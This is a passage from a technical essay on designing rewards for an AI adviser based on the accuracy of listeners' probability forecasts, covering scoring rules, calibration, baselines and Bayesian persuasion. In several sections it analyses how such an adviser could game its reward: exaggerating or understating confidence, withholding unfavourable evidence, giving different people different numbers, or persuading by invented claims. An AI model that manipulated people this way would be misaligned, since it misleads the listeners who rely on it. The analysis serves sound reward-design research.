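| Only that accuracy pays best | 21.7% | 20.3% |

With full information, false reports were off by about 17 points on average, and more of them erred towards 50% than towards the nearer extreme. Another group of students started with only the general statement but saw their chances of winning after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Risk aversion did not explain the pattern, since more risk-averse students were no more likely to misreport. Some students explained afterwards that answering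 50% gave them a 75% chance of the prize whatever happened. When Danz and colleagues asked 162 people to choose from the list of lotteries, without mentioning beliefs, most did not pick the one with the best overall chance of winning.

The same thing happened with beliefs people had to form themselves. Students in another experiment competed against three others at adding numbers, then reported the chance that they had come first. Without the detailed payoffs, men put that chance 15 points higher than women who had performed equally well. With the payoffs, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. A developer comparing the listeners of two advisers could miss a real difference in the same way.

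Reports that drift towards 50% also give the adviser a reason to exaggerate. Danz and colleagues estimate that when the true chance was 20% or 80%, reports moved about 29% of the way to 50%. If a listener always shaded her answers that much, she would say 71% when she believed 80%. An adviser who believes 80% would earn most by making her believe 92%, because she would then report 80%.

Researchers disagree about how general the problem is. Healy and Kagel studied teams and examined their chat messages. Under the same lottery rule, they found very little misreporting on easy questions and little sign that people were trying to manipulate the rule. When they repeated the Danz experiment, the results depended on the interface. But *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) found that the lottery rule took more time and effort than simply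 asking people, and produced larger errors.

Healy prefers a list of choices. Each row offers the listener a choice between $8 if the event happens and a stated chance of $8. The stated chance rises from 1% in the first row to 100% in the last, and one randomly chosen row counts for payment. The row where she switches from the event to the stated chance gives her probability. She never has to combine two chances, and if she lies, she gets the option she likes less on some rows. However, Banko-Ferran and colleagues found that a closely related method also reduced accuracy online, though by less than the lottery rule.

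These results make a weaker case for a flat fee here, because nobody in the urn experiments had just spent ten minutes with a persuasive adviser. A small payment for accuracy gives a listener some reason to disagree with an adviser she doubts. The lottery rule seems a reasonable starting point, with a short, truthful statement that accuracy pays best and the full details available on request. Only one of the 60 students who got the bare statement asked for the details. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about incentives that work best when people don't understand them, and suggest asking coarser questions instead, such as whether the chance is above 30%. The developer can test whichever method it chooses by giving some listeners a known chance and checking whether they report it.

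### Prizes for the best forecaster

Forecasting sites and tournaments are an obvious place to find listeners, but many of them reward only the top-ranked forecasters. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, show how this distorts reports even when a proper scoring rule decides the ranking. Suppose two people forecast a single event, and the first believes it has an 80% chance while the second believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. Reporting 95% instead would raise her chance of winning to 80%, by her own estimate, because she would then win if the event happens.

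People competing for prizes do sometimes choose their forecasts to win rather than to report what they believe. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results told the organisers that he had modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the prizes. If listeners exaggerate their probabilities to win, an adviser scored on their reports can gain by leaving them less confident than the adviser is. When one adviser tells every listener 70%, they also have a reason to report something else, since repeating that number won't set them apart.

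Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a single prize can make honesty strictly best unless chance plays some part in choosing the winner. Their solution is a lottery. With n forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, each person's chance of the prize is

1/n + (her score − the average score of the others)/n.

The forecasters' chances of winning the prize always add up to 1. A forecaster can't affect the others' scores, so she maximises her chance by maximising her own expected score, which under a proper rule means reporting what she believes. With the quadratic score 1 − (p − y)², the forecaster who believes 80% expects a 50.5% chance of the prize if she says so, and 49.4% if she says 95%. On a single event, though, a better forecaster has only a slightly better chance of winning. For many independent events, Witkowski and colleagues run a separate lottery on each one and give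 the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win.

### Answers in words

People seldom speak in percentages. A listener may say only that a bill is "fairly likely" to pass, and someone then has to convert that into a number. If the bill passes, her Brier loss is 0.16 if "fairly likely" is taken to mean 60%, but 0.04 if it is taken to mean 80%. The choice of number alone would change the loss used to set the adviser's reward by a factor of four.

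Even professionals differ widely in how they interpret words for probability. In 1951 the CIA's estimators agreed to describe an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the estimators, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Official scales also differ. American intelligence analysts use "likely" for 55% to 80%, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses it for 66% and above.

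The best solution is to ask listeners for a number. Where that isn't practical, each listener can say beforehand what number she means by each phrase, such as "fairly likely", and the developer can use her list to convert her answers. It would be a mistake to base the numbers on how often the events she describes with each phrase happen. If she means 80% by "fairly likely" and those events happen 55% of the time, converting the phrase to 55% would hide her overconfidence from the score.

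A language model could convert a listener's words into a probability, but its guess may not match what the listener meant. In *Elicitation GPT*, Wu and Hartline (2024) avoid asking a model for probabilities. They score written answers against a reference text, and tested this method on students' reviews of one another's homework, with the instructor's reviews as the reference. The model first summarises the instructor's reviews of one problem into a list of points, such as whether a proof has a gap. It then records whether each review agrees with a point, disagrees or does not address it. A proper scoring rule compares the student's entries with the instructor's, taking account of how common each point is. The scores ranked the reviews much as the instructor did, and matched students' overall course grades better than the instructor's own review scores did.

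This method can't replace p1. It assumes that a person either knows the truth about a point or knows only how common it is, so it can't represent a belief of 70%. It also needs a reliable text to compare with, and before the vote no such text exists for whether the bill will pass, though one may exist for the facts behind the forecast. If the committee minutes record which members support the bill and what the chairman has demanded, the developer could ask the listener to explain her probability in a few sentences and score the explanation against the minutes. A listener who had merely repeated "80%" would have little to write.

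## Defining the reward

The developer must then turn p0, p1 and the outcome into a reward for the adviser. Rewarding the adviser only for the listener's calibration would be a mistake, because a listener who always states the base rate is already perfectly calibrated.

### Why calibration makes a poor target

Suppose 30 of 100 events happen. Listener A says 30% every time. Listener B says 10% for fifty of the events, of which 5 happen, and 50% for the other fifty, of which 25 happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but A's mean Brier loss is 0.21 and B's is 0.17.

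The meteorologist Allan Murphy gave a formula that accounts for the difference in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Group the events by the probability the listener gave them. For each group, let w be its share of all the events, P the probability she stated and f the frequency with which its events happened. Let F be the frequency across all the events. Then

mean Brier loss = Σ w(P − f)² − Σ w(f − F)² + F(1 − F).

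A persuaded person's average Brier loss equals her miscalibration minus her discrimination plus the base uncertainty, which depends only on the events. This follows from the identity that proves the Brier loss proper. If she gives probability P to each event in a group and a fraction f of them happen, her average loss on that group is (P − f)² + f(1 − f). The average of (P − f)² over all groups, weighted by their size, is her miscalibration. If F is the fraction of all events that happen, the same weighted average of f(1 − f) is the base uncertainty, F(1 − F), minus the variance of f around F, which is her discrimination.

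Here the base uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. B's discrimination is half of (0.1 − 0.3)² plus half of (0.5 − 0.3)², which is 0.04. Listener C sorts the events exactly as B does, but says 20% and 60%:

| Listener | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Base uncertainty | Mean Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (30% every time) | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B (10% and 50%) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| C (20% and 60%) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

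A reward for calibration would rank C below A, although C has a better idea of what will happen. Zhu and Ebert, who work on forecast verification, point out that statistical correction can repair a forecaster's calibration afterwards but can't improve her discrimination. Miscalibration still matters for a listener, because subtracting ten points from C's answers in a spreadsheet doesn't change what C believes or how she acts.

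Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shows that each part is also a difference between two losses. C's miscalibration is how much her loss would fall if the true frequencies replaced her numbers (0.18 − 0.17), and her discrimination is how much lower that corrected loss is than the loss from always giving the base rate (0.21 − 0.17). Developers need many events per group to estimate these differences. If a hundred listeners give a hundred different probabilities, each group contains one event, every frequency is 0 or 1, and the corrected loss is zero. According to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, estimates from a sample make recalibration look more useful than it is.

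The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error*. The developer sorts the stated probabilities into bins, often ten of equal width, and finds the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the fraction of events that happened. The error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. It is 0 for A and B, and 0.10 for C.

Expected calibration error is not proper, because an honest forecaster can do worse than one who always gives the same answer. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives the example of events whose true probabilities lie anywhere between one third and two thirds. Someone who always says 50% has an error close to zero over many events. Someone who states the true probabilities gives a different number each time, so without bins each answer is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1, and her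 error is at least one third. Using ten bins reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Over 100 such events, the honest forecaster has an error of about 0.08 from chance alone, because her answers are split among four bins, while the person who always says 50% has an error of about 0.04.

Hartline and colleagues also prove that replacing all of a forecaster's answers with their average never increases the error under the established calibration measures, whatever the outcomes. An adviser rewarded for its listeners' calibration could therefore do well by telling everyone the same probability.

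An adviser that sees outcomes as they arrive can also make its listeners look better calibrated by withholding what it knows. Suppose its listeners have said 50% about 100 events, and only 45 happened. If the adviser then leaves them at 50% on ten events that it knows will happen, the record becomes 55 out of 110 and looks perfectly calibrated. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) describes a strategy of this kind. It also proves that when outcomes arrive one at a time, no measure that reliably separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters can make honesty exactly optimal.

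Hartline and colleagues offer an honest measure for questions that the developer scores together. It splits the answers into two bins at a random boundary, squares the total error in each bin, and averages the result over all possible boundaries. But the measure goes to zero for any calibrated forecaster as the number of events grows, so over thousands of events it would hardly distinguish A from B. A forecaster can also become calibrated without knowing anything about the events. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) cites a 1998 result that some forecasting procedures are certain to become calibrated in the long run, whatever happens.

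Developers should still report calibration. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows that people who trust calibrated forecasts do at least about as well over many decisions as they would by relying on the base rate, whatever their stakes. A forecaster who aims only for a low Brier loss can't guarantee this for everyone.

### Brier loss or log score

The Brier loss on one answer lies between 0 and 1, but the log score has no lower limit. If one of ten thousand listeners says 0% and the event happens, the average log score is minus infinity, whatever the others say. People do say 0% and 100%, sometimes carelessly, so a developer using the log score has to limit how low it can go.

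The argument for the log score is that it is more sensitive than the Brier score to errors in probabilities near 0 or 1. Suppose the adviser believes that a dam has a 1% chance of failing and leaves the listener at 0.1%, while on another question it believes 60% and leaves her at 50%. In expectation, the Brier score penalizes the second error over 120 times as heavily as the first, and the log score penalizes it only 1.4 times as heavily. For dam failures, the log score is probably closer to what the developer wants. But when the question is whether a bill will pass, a listener who says 99% may only mean "almost certainly", and the log score would make the adviser's reward depend heavily on a distinction she did not intend.

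The log score also gives a somewhat stronger incentive to do research. In the coin-flipping problem that Neyman and colleagues study, their index of how well each rule encourages precision is 0.260 for the log score and 0.279 for the quadratic rule, where lower is better. If flips are cheap and both rules pay the same on average, the predictor's error is about 7% smaller under the log score.

Developers usually limit the log score with a probability floor. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) counted any probability below 0.1% as 0.1% and any above 99.9% as 99.9%, which made the worst possible score about −6.9. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a log score with a floor is no longer exactly proper. How much this matters depends on how the developer applies the floor.

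If the developer limits the stated probability at both ends, as Turtel and colleagues did, a listener who believes the probability is 0.01% gets the same score for any answer from 0% to 0.1%. Her honest answer is still one of the best available, but no longer the only one. If the developer instead leaves the stated probability alone and only stops the score from falling below −6.9, a listener can sometimes expect a better score by exaggerating. One who believes the probability is 0.2% expects a score of −0.0144 if she says so and −0.0138 if she says 0%. An adviser scored on her answer would then have a reason to tell her that small risks are zero.

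Training on the log score and training on the Brier loss have given similar results. Turtel and colleagues trained copies of one language model to forecast 7,076 resolved yes/no questions, changing only the scoring rule, then tested them on 965 others. Training on either rule reduced the mean Brier loss from 0.186 to 0.165. The log-trained model was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.043 compared with 0.057, while the Brier-trained model discriminated slightly better. When they repeated these two runs with three random seeds, the small differences in overall performance varied with the seed, but the log-trained model's forecasts still contained less random variation and the Brier-trained model's still contained more information about the outcomes. Another proper rule, which concentrates on errors near 50%, did worse, with a Brier loss of 0.173 and a calibration error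 of 0.095.

These were the models' own forecasts, and nobody has made the same comparison with listeners' forecasts. The Brier loss seems the better default, since people often give careless extreme answers. The log score suits questions about rare disasters, with a minimum probability for either outcome set well below the smallest risk that matters.

### Final score or improvement

The simplest reward is the *final-score reward*, which depends only on the listener's probability after the exchange. With the Brier loss, it is −(p1 − y)². The *improvement reward* is the amount by which the exchange reduced her loss, (p0 − y)² − (p1 − y)². The adviser's expected loss at any probability p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and the last part cancels, so the expected improvement is

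(p0 − q)² − (p1 − q)².

Suppose the listener starts at 40% and the adviser believes 70%. Moving her to 70% earns an expected reward of 0.09. Moving her halfway, to 55%, earns 0.0675, because the squared error falls fastest at the start. Moving her to 85% also earns 0.0675, and moving her to 100% earns nothing, since she ends up as far from 70% as she began.

For a given listener and question, the final-score and improvement rewards favour the same messages, because p0 is fixed before the adviser starts talking. They can differ when the adviser chooses the listener or the question. Suppose one listener correctly says 95% about an easy question, and another says 20% about a question where the right answer is 50%. The final-score reward is higher for the first conversation, where the expected loss is 0.05 even if the adviser says nothing useful. Correcting the second listener leaves an expected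 loss of 0.25 but earns an improvement reward of 0.09. Seeking out badly mistaken people is usually worthwhile, as long as the adviser did not cause their mistakes.

Either the improvement reward or the final-loss reward can be the noisier one. If the conversation moves the listener from 40% to 70%, her improvement differs by 0.60 between the two possible outcomes, while her final loss differs by only 0.40. If it moves her from 90% to 95%, the improvement differs by 0.10 and the final loss by 0.90. The improvement reward is therefore less noisy when listeners move only a little.

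Dividing by her earlier loss, unlike subtracting it, changes what the adviser should say. Suppose the developer rewards the percentage by which her loss fell. Her earlier forecast of 40% would have given her a loss of 0.36 if the bill passed and 0.16 if it failed, so the division gives errors more than twice as much weight when the bill fails. An adviser who believes the bill has a 70% chance of passing would then maximize its expected reward by moving her to 51%.

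Some training methods have a similar effect because they divide each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group of attempts. Ye and colleagues prove in *AlphaBet* that this can change which probability gets the highest reward, whereas subtracting the group's average does not. If the attempts all leave the listener close to 70%, the Brier loss varies less between attempts when the event happens than when it doesn't, and the probability with the highest reward shifts to about 84%. In their experiments on models' own forecasts, dividing by the standard deviation made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the model's top answer was right.

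The improvement reward has the same form as a *market scoring rule*, which Hanson designed for groups of forecasters (*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, 2007). Traders take turns revising a shared probability, and whoever changes it receives the score of the new number and pays the score of the old one. A trader who changes nothing earns nothing, and one who moves the number to her own belief expects a profit. An adviser is in a similar position, but the number it wants to change is the listener's belief, so it has to persuade her.

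Each reward is measured from the probability where the previous one ended, so the total depends only on the first and last probabilities. Suppose one adviser moves the listener from 40% to 55% and another moves her from 55% to 70%. If 70% is right, their expected rewards are 0.0675 and 0.0225, which add up to 0.09, the same as for a single adviser who moves her from 40% to 70%. A developer can use this to divide the credit among several advisers, or among the messages in one conversation. An adviser that first misleads her to 20% and then corrects her to 70% has expected rewards of −0.16 and 0.25, which also add up to 0.09.

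Hanson prefers the logarithmic version for markets on many linked events, because a bet on A given B doesn't change the probability of B. When used to score an adviser, the log version gives an infinite improvement if the listener moves from 0% to 5% and the event happens, so the floor must apply to p0 as well as p1.

### Choosing a baseline

The baseline can be the listener's own earlier answer, the answers of a control group that never met the adviser, or the forecast of a crowd or market. As long as the adviser can't influence the baseline, the choice affects what the reward measures but not what the adviser should say. Suppose the adviser correctly believes the bill has a 70% chance and moves the listener from 40% to 70%. People in the control group also started at 40% and all say 50% after ten minutes of reading on their own. The market price implies 60%.

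| Baseline | Probability | Adviser's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| The listener's own p0 | 40% | 0.09 |
| Control group | 50% | 0.04 |
| Market | 60% | 0.01 |

The listener's own first answer is an easy baseline to collect, and it accounts for what she already knew. However, using it credits the adviser for changes it didn't cause. If she carelessly answers 95%, then says 60% when asked again without any advice, and 60% is right, the adviser still gets an expected reward of 0.12.

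A control group corrects for this. In the example, people would have made more than half of the improvement without the adviser. The developer should randomly assign people to the two groups and average the control group's losses, not its probabilities. If half the control group said 30% and half said 70%, their average answer would still be 50%, but their average expected loss would be 0.04 higher than if everyone had said 50%. The drawback is that every question needs extra people who get no advice, which is easier to arrange for a test than for every conversation in training.

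A market or crowd baseline measures whether the listener ends up with a better forecast than she could have looked up. This is a demanding standard, since an adviser that brought her from 40% to 60% in the example would get no reward, although it cut her expected loss by 0.08. The adviser still gets the highest expected reward for bringing her to 70%, because the market's loss is the same whatever she forecasts. That would not be true if the reward used the market price in place of the outcome.

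Siegert argues that the base rate, which developers often use for comparison because it is easy to calculate, is often too weak a standard. He analysed forecasts of average summer temperatures in Europe from 1983 to 2009. After correction, they beat the long-run average by 0.079 degrees on a standard measure of error, but beat a simple forecast based on the previous summer by only 0.043 degrees. The long-run average was easier to beat because temperatures were rising and it ignored the trend.

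Foster and Hart propose a stricter test called *calibeating*. A forecaster passes if she does at least as well as the reference forecaster would have done with perfect calibration. If the reference is listener C, whose loss is 0.18, a forecaster with a loss of 0.175 beats C but fails the test, because correcting C's labels would have lowered C's loss to 0.17. An adviser that beat a market but failed this test would have added no information about which events were likely. Foster and Hart also show that a forecaster can pass under the Brier loss and fail under another proper rule, so a second rule is a useful check on the result.

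### What an average over listeners hides

The developer will usually train or judge the adviser on its average reward over many listeners. Suppose ten people ask about the bill and the right probability is 70%. Six start at 40% and end at 70%, and each gains 0.09. The other four start at 70%, but the adviser's enthusiasm moves them to 90%, and each loses 0.04. The average is a gain of 0.038, although the adviser misled four of the ten. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so one person who moves from 0% to 70% gains 0.49, enough to offset the harm to twelve people who move from 70% to 90%.

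An average over questions can hide a similar failure. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracked the probabilities AI forecasters gave as they did research. The forecasts generally improved, but on one set of 229 questions, one forecaster's confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9% while its Brier loss got slightly worse, from 0.176 to 0.183.

A listener can make a worse decision even when her Brier loss falls. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of costing her firm 1 unit, and insurance against it costs 0.4. At first she puts the chance at 5% and rightly doesn't buy the insurance. The adviser then moves her to 50%, which is closer to 30%, so her expected Brier loss falls by about 0.02. But she now buys the insurance, paying 0.4 to avoid an expected cost of 0.3. The Brier loss averages over all possible prices, so it can improve while someone who faces a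 particular price does worse. Kleinberg and colleagues propose U-calibration error, which compares a set of forecasts with the base rate under whichever bounded proper scoring rule makes the forecasts do worst by comparison. A developer could use it to check whether any type of decision-maker would have been better off with the base rate.

Building protection against harm into the reward, for example by counting every increase in a listener's loss twice, would make the reward improper. Suppose a listener gives a bill a 40% chance of passing and the adviser believes the chance is 70%. The adviser would do best to leave her at about 54%, because the double penalty applies whenever the bill fails, even if the advice was sound. A single outcome can't show whether the advice harmed someone. It is better to keep the plain average as the reward and compare the advised listeners with the control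 group separately for people who started out nearly right, people who started far off, experts and beginners. Each group needs many different questions, because ten people who ask about the same bill share one outcome.

The improvement reward with the Brier loss is a reasonable starting point for most questions, along with a control group when the developer tests the adviser on people. The table gives the main reasons for each choice.

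| Option | What speaks for it |
|---|---|
| Brier loss | No single answer can dominate the average, and it needs no floor |
| Log score | It separates small risks from tiny ones and encourages slightly more research |
| Final-score reward | It needs only one answer from each listener |
| Improvement reward | It gives no credit for what the listener already knew |
| Baseline: listener's own p0 | It is cheap and available for every conversation |
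| Baseline: control group | It removes improvements that would have happened anyway |
| Baseline: crowd or market | It shows whether the listener ends up better informed than the public forecast |
| Average over all listeners | It keeps the reward proper |
| Separate results for each group | They reveal harm that the average conceals |

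## Checking when honest advice pays best

A developer who rewards an adviser for the accuracy of p1 hopes to get honest advice. Whether honesty earns the adviser the highest reward depends on how the listener responds to advice.

Suppose the adviser believes that the bill has an 80% chance of passing, so q = 0.8. By the algebra that proves the Brier loss proper, its expected loss is

(p1 − q)² + q(1 − q).

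The last term, 0.16 here, is uncertainty that the adviser could reduce only by learning more about the bill before speaking. The other term is the squared distance between the listener's belief and the adviser's. It is zero if she ends at 80%, and 0.04 if the adviser hedges and leaves her at 60%.

Other strictly proper rules measure the distance differently but lead to the same conclusion. Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, a doctoral dissertation, describes how a convex function F characterises each proper rule. Leaving the listener at p1 instead of q costs the adviser, in expectation,

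F(q) − F(p1) − F′(p1)(q − p1),

which mathematicians call a Bregman divergence. If one draws the tangent to the curve F at p1, it is the height of the curve above that tangent at q. A strictly convex curve lies above its tangents everywhere except where they touch, so the cost is zero only when p1 = q. With F(p) = p², it equals (p1 − q)².

These formulas don't include the adviser's message, so the adviser expects the same reward whether it brings the listener to 80% by quoting the committee minutes, inventing a scandal or sounding confident. Honest advice maximizes the expected reward only when it is the best way to bring her to q.

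### A listener who knows the adviser's policy

In the most favourable case, the listener knows how the adviser decides what to tell her and draws the correct conclusions. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, illustrated this case with a prosecutor and a judge who both start with a 30% probability that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He designs an investigation by choosing which witnesses to call and which tests to order, and the law requires him to report the full result. The judge knows the design, updates her belief by Bayes' rule and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%.

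If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge still thinks each defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty and acquits everyone. If the investigation reveals the truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. He does better with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it implicates 30 guilty people and 30 innocent people. The judge knows this, so she gives each of them exactly a 50% chance of being guilty and convicts all 60, even though she knows that only 30 are guilty.

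Suppose instead that the prosecutor's reward depended on the judge's Brier loss:

| Policy | Judge's belief in guilt | Convictions | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 30% for everyone | 0% | 0.21 |
| Investigation that maximises convictions | 0% for 40 defendants, 50% for 60 | 60% | 0.15 |
| Full disclosure | 0% for 70 defendants, 100% for 30 | 30% | 0 |

The middle figure is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.25, because a belief of 50% receives a penalty of 0.25 whatever the truth is. A prosecutor scored on the judge's accuracy would do best by revealing everything.

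Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that full disclosure is the adviser's only optimal policy whenever the adviser's payoff is a strictly convex function of the judge's belief. The beliefs the judge might hold after seeing evidence average to the belief she started with, so a strictly convex payoff is higher on average when evidence can change her belief. When her belief p is correct given what she knows, the adviser's expected reward is −p(1 − p), or p² − p, which is strictly convex. Every other strictly proper rule also gives a strictly convex payoff. An adviser seldom knows how a bill will turn out, but Kamenica and Gentzkow allow for this by treating the best evidence the adviser could obtain as the truth to be revealed, so full disclosure means passing on everything the adviser could find out.

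The slanted investigation still lowered the judge's loss from 0.21 to 0.15, so an adviser can improve a listener's score while serving its own interests. The judge is also perfectly calibrated under all three policies. Under the slanted one, half of the people she puts at 50% are guilty, and none of those she puts at 0% are. A developer who checked only her calibration would miss the slant. To notice it, the developer would have to know that a loss of zero was possible.

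The prosecutor in this model can't lie or conceal the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome is the same if he may conceal things, provided the judge can verify whatever he does say. On the forum LessWrong, an economist suggested applying the model to persuasive AI, in a discussion also titled *Bayesian persuasion*. Replies objected that the harder problem is getting an AI to tell the truth at all, which the model takes for granted, and that a real AI might sway the judge through something other than Bayesian updating.

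A reward for accuracy partly answers the first objection, because an adviser that wants the listener to end at q has no reason to lie to someone who takes its words at face value. But codes other than honest reporting would work equally well. If the adviser always adds ten points to q and the listener always subtracts ten, she ends at q every time, although every number the adviser states is false. Those numbers would mislead a newcomer who took them literally.

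The prosecutor and the judge also start from the same prior, but an adviser and its listener often won't. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows, roughly, that when two people start from different priors, each expects more informative evidence to bring the other's belief closer, on average, to his own prior. An adviser that thinks a listener's prior is wrong therefore has some reason to show her the evidence, but perhaps not all of it.

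Suppose the adviser starts with a 50% probability that the bill will pass and the listener with 80%, and the adviser then sees a poll of committee members. A favourable poll is twice as likely if the bill will pass as if it won't, and an unfavourable poll is twice as likely if it won't pass as if it will. A favourable poll moves the adviser to 67%, but would move the listener to 89%. The adviser wants her at 67%, so it does better to withhold the poll. Averaged over both poll results, the squared gap between their probabilities is 0.12 if the adviser shows her no polls, 0.08 if it shows her every poll, and 0.06 if it shows her only unfavourable polls and she doesn't realise that others exist. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (2016) gives conditions under which a sender can gain from persuasion for almost every pair of different priors, even where a shared prior would leave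 nothing to gain.

### A listener who moves part of the way

Listeners often have good reason to discount what an adviser tells them. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, studied someone who has her own forecast and an AI's but doesn't know how accurate the AI is. If she is sure that the AI is at least slightly informative and that its errors don't tend to coincide with hers, she can give its forecast a small weight and be certain of gaining on average. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, she can be certain of a gain only if the AI is good enough, or she is bad enough, to make up for the overlap. On forecasting and social science questions, Byun and Wilder found that people's errors did tend to coincide with language models'. Telling the models to look for factors that others had missed reduced the overlap but did not consistently remove it.

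Suppose the adviser believes 80%, and the listener starts at 40% and moves only halfway to any number the adviser states. If the adviser says 80%, she ends at 60%, and the expected loss is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. If it says 100%, she ends at 70%, and the expected loss is 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17. Exaggerating improves the adviser's expected score and makes the listener's belief more accurate.

If she moves a fraction w of the way from p0 to the probability the adviser states, the adviser's best statement is p0 + (q − p0)/w, or the nearest number to it between 0% and 100%.

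| How far the listener moves towards the stated number | Adviser's best statement | Where she ends |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the way | 100% | 70% |
| 80% of the way | 90% | 80% |
| All the way | 80% | 80% |
| 150% of the way, overshooting it | 67% | 80% |

Honesty is best only in the third row. With a listener who overreacts, the adviser gains by understating its belief.

It can be impossible to tell from an average which of these cases applies. Suppose half of all listeners adopt the stated number and the other half ignore it and stay at 40%. On average they move halfway, like the listener above, but now the adviser does best by saying 80%. Exaggerating can't help the people who ignore the advice, and it moves the others past the right number. Exaggerating can still be worthwhile if a bolder statement persuades more people. Saying 90% is better if it raises the share who adopt the stated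 number from 50% to just over 53%, and saying 100% is better if it raises the share above 67%. A developer therefore needs to know how individual listeners respond and whether they are more likely to adopt a number when it is stated more confidently.

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collects formulas for listeners who depart from Bayes' rule. In one, a conservative listener ends at a weighted average of her starting belief and the belief that the evidence supports, like the listener who moves halfway. In another, due to Grether, the listener gives too much or too little weight to the evidence or to her starting belief. For example, evidence that should move her from 40% to 80% should multiply her odds by six. If she gives it half its proper weight, she multiplies them by the square root of six and ends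 at 62%.

Cheng and colleagues also trained small language models to act as the prosecution in cases from the Old Bailey, London's old criminal court. Models that practised on several kinds of simulated judge changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models that practised only on Bayesian judges. The judges were also language models, so this is evidence that an adviser can learn to adapt its tactics to its listener, but not that the same tactics work on people.

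### How people respond to stated confidence

A language model's confidence is often a better guide to whether its answer is right than its readers' judgments are. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 people read a model's answer and explanation, then gave the probability that the answer was right. The model's own confidence was calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the models' confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations gave the right one a higher probability only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People also overestimated the models' accuracy.

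In further experiments, the explanations began with phrases like "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and people were more or less confident accordingly. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases where the wording matched the model's own confidence, people judged its reliability better. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they knew too little to replace an answer they rightly doubted. Longer explanations also made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. An adviser scored on p1 could therefore move a cautious listener closer to 80% by writing more. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old, so the gaps may differ for current ones. The effect of length probably depends more on the readers than on the model.

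*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) is the nearest thing to a direct test of the exaggeration problem. The researchers chose the AI's stated confidence to minimise the log loss of people's final answers, which amounts to scoring an adviser by its listeners' beliefs. The resulting adviser overstated its confidence. With the original advice, people had left their answers unchanged about half of the time. In a repeat with British participants, the exaggerated version increased the share of changed answers by 14 percentage points, far more than the three or so that made "90%" worthwhile in the example above. Accuracy was 8.5 points higher with the exaggerated advice when people dated paintings, and 1.7 points higher when they identified American cities from photographs.

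Participants received no feedback on whether the advice was right, so they had little chance of noticing the exaggeration. The "AI" was the average answer of earlier participants, and it was right about 90% of the time on these two tasks, so following it was a good idea. The researchers accept that their AI can mislead the user and say the method isn't suitable for practical use.

More recent work suggests that exaggeration would stop working once people had enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an AI's answers to a visual puzzle they could not solve themselves, along with the AI's stated confidence. People judged whether each answer was right and found out immediately. For one group, the AI was so overconfident that answers given with 75% confidence were right only about half the time. This group learned to discount the AI's confidence, and went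 from judging 55% of the answers correctly in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten of 50. People did just as well when the AI was underconfident, but when high confidence meant that it was probably wrong, 44% of people never learned to use its confidence.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also found that people adjusted how much they relied on a language model when they learned the right answers. But they relied on it heavily from the start, and continued to rely on it somewhat despite strong evidence that it was unhelpful. In final rounds without feedback, models changed people's minds 89% of the time in an experiment where people began unsure, and 44% of the time in one where they began confident. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar effect of initial confidence. Each extra point on its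 confidence scale reduced the odds that someone would adopt a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. After seeing the AI's answers, people were right only about 50% of the time, although they knew it had been right about 76% of the time. The AI's explanations made them more confident but no more accurate.

If confident people adjust their estimates less in response to advice, an adviser scored on p1 has a reason to give them more extreme advice than it gives everyone else. It might then tell one colleague "80%" and another "100%" when they ask about the same bill, even though its own belief is the same both times.

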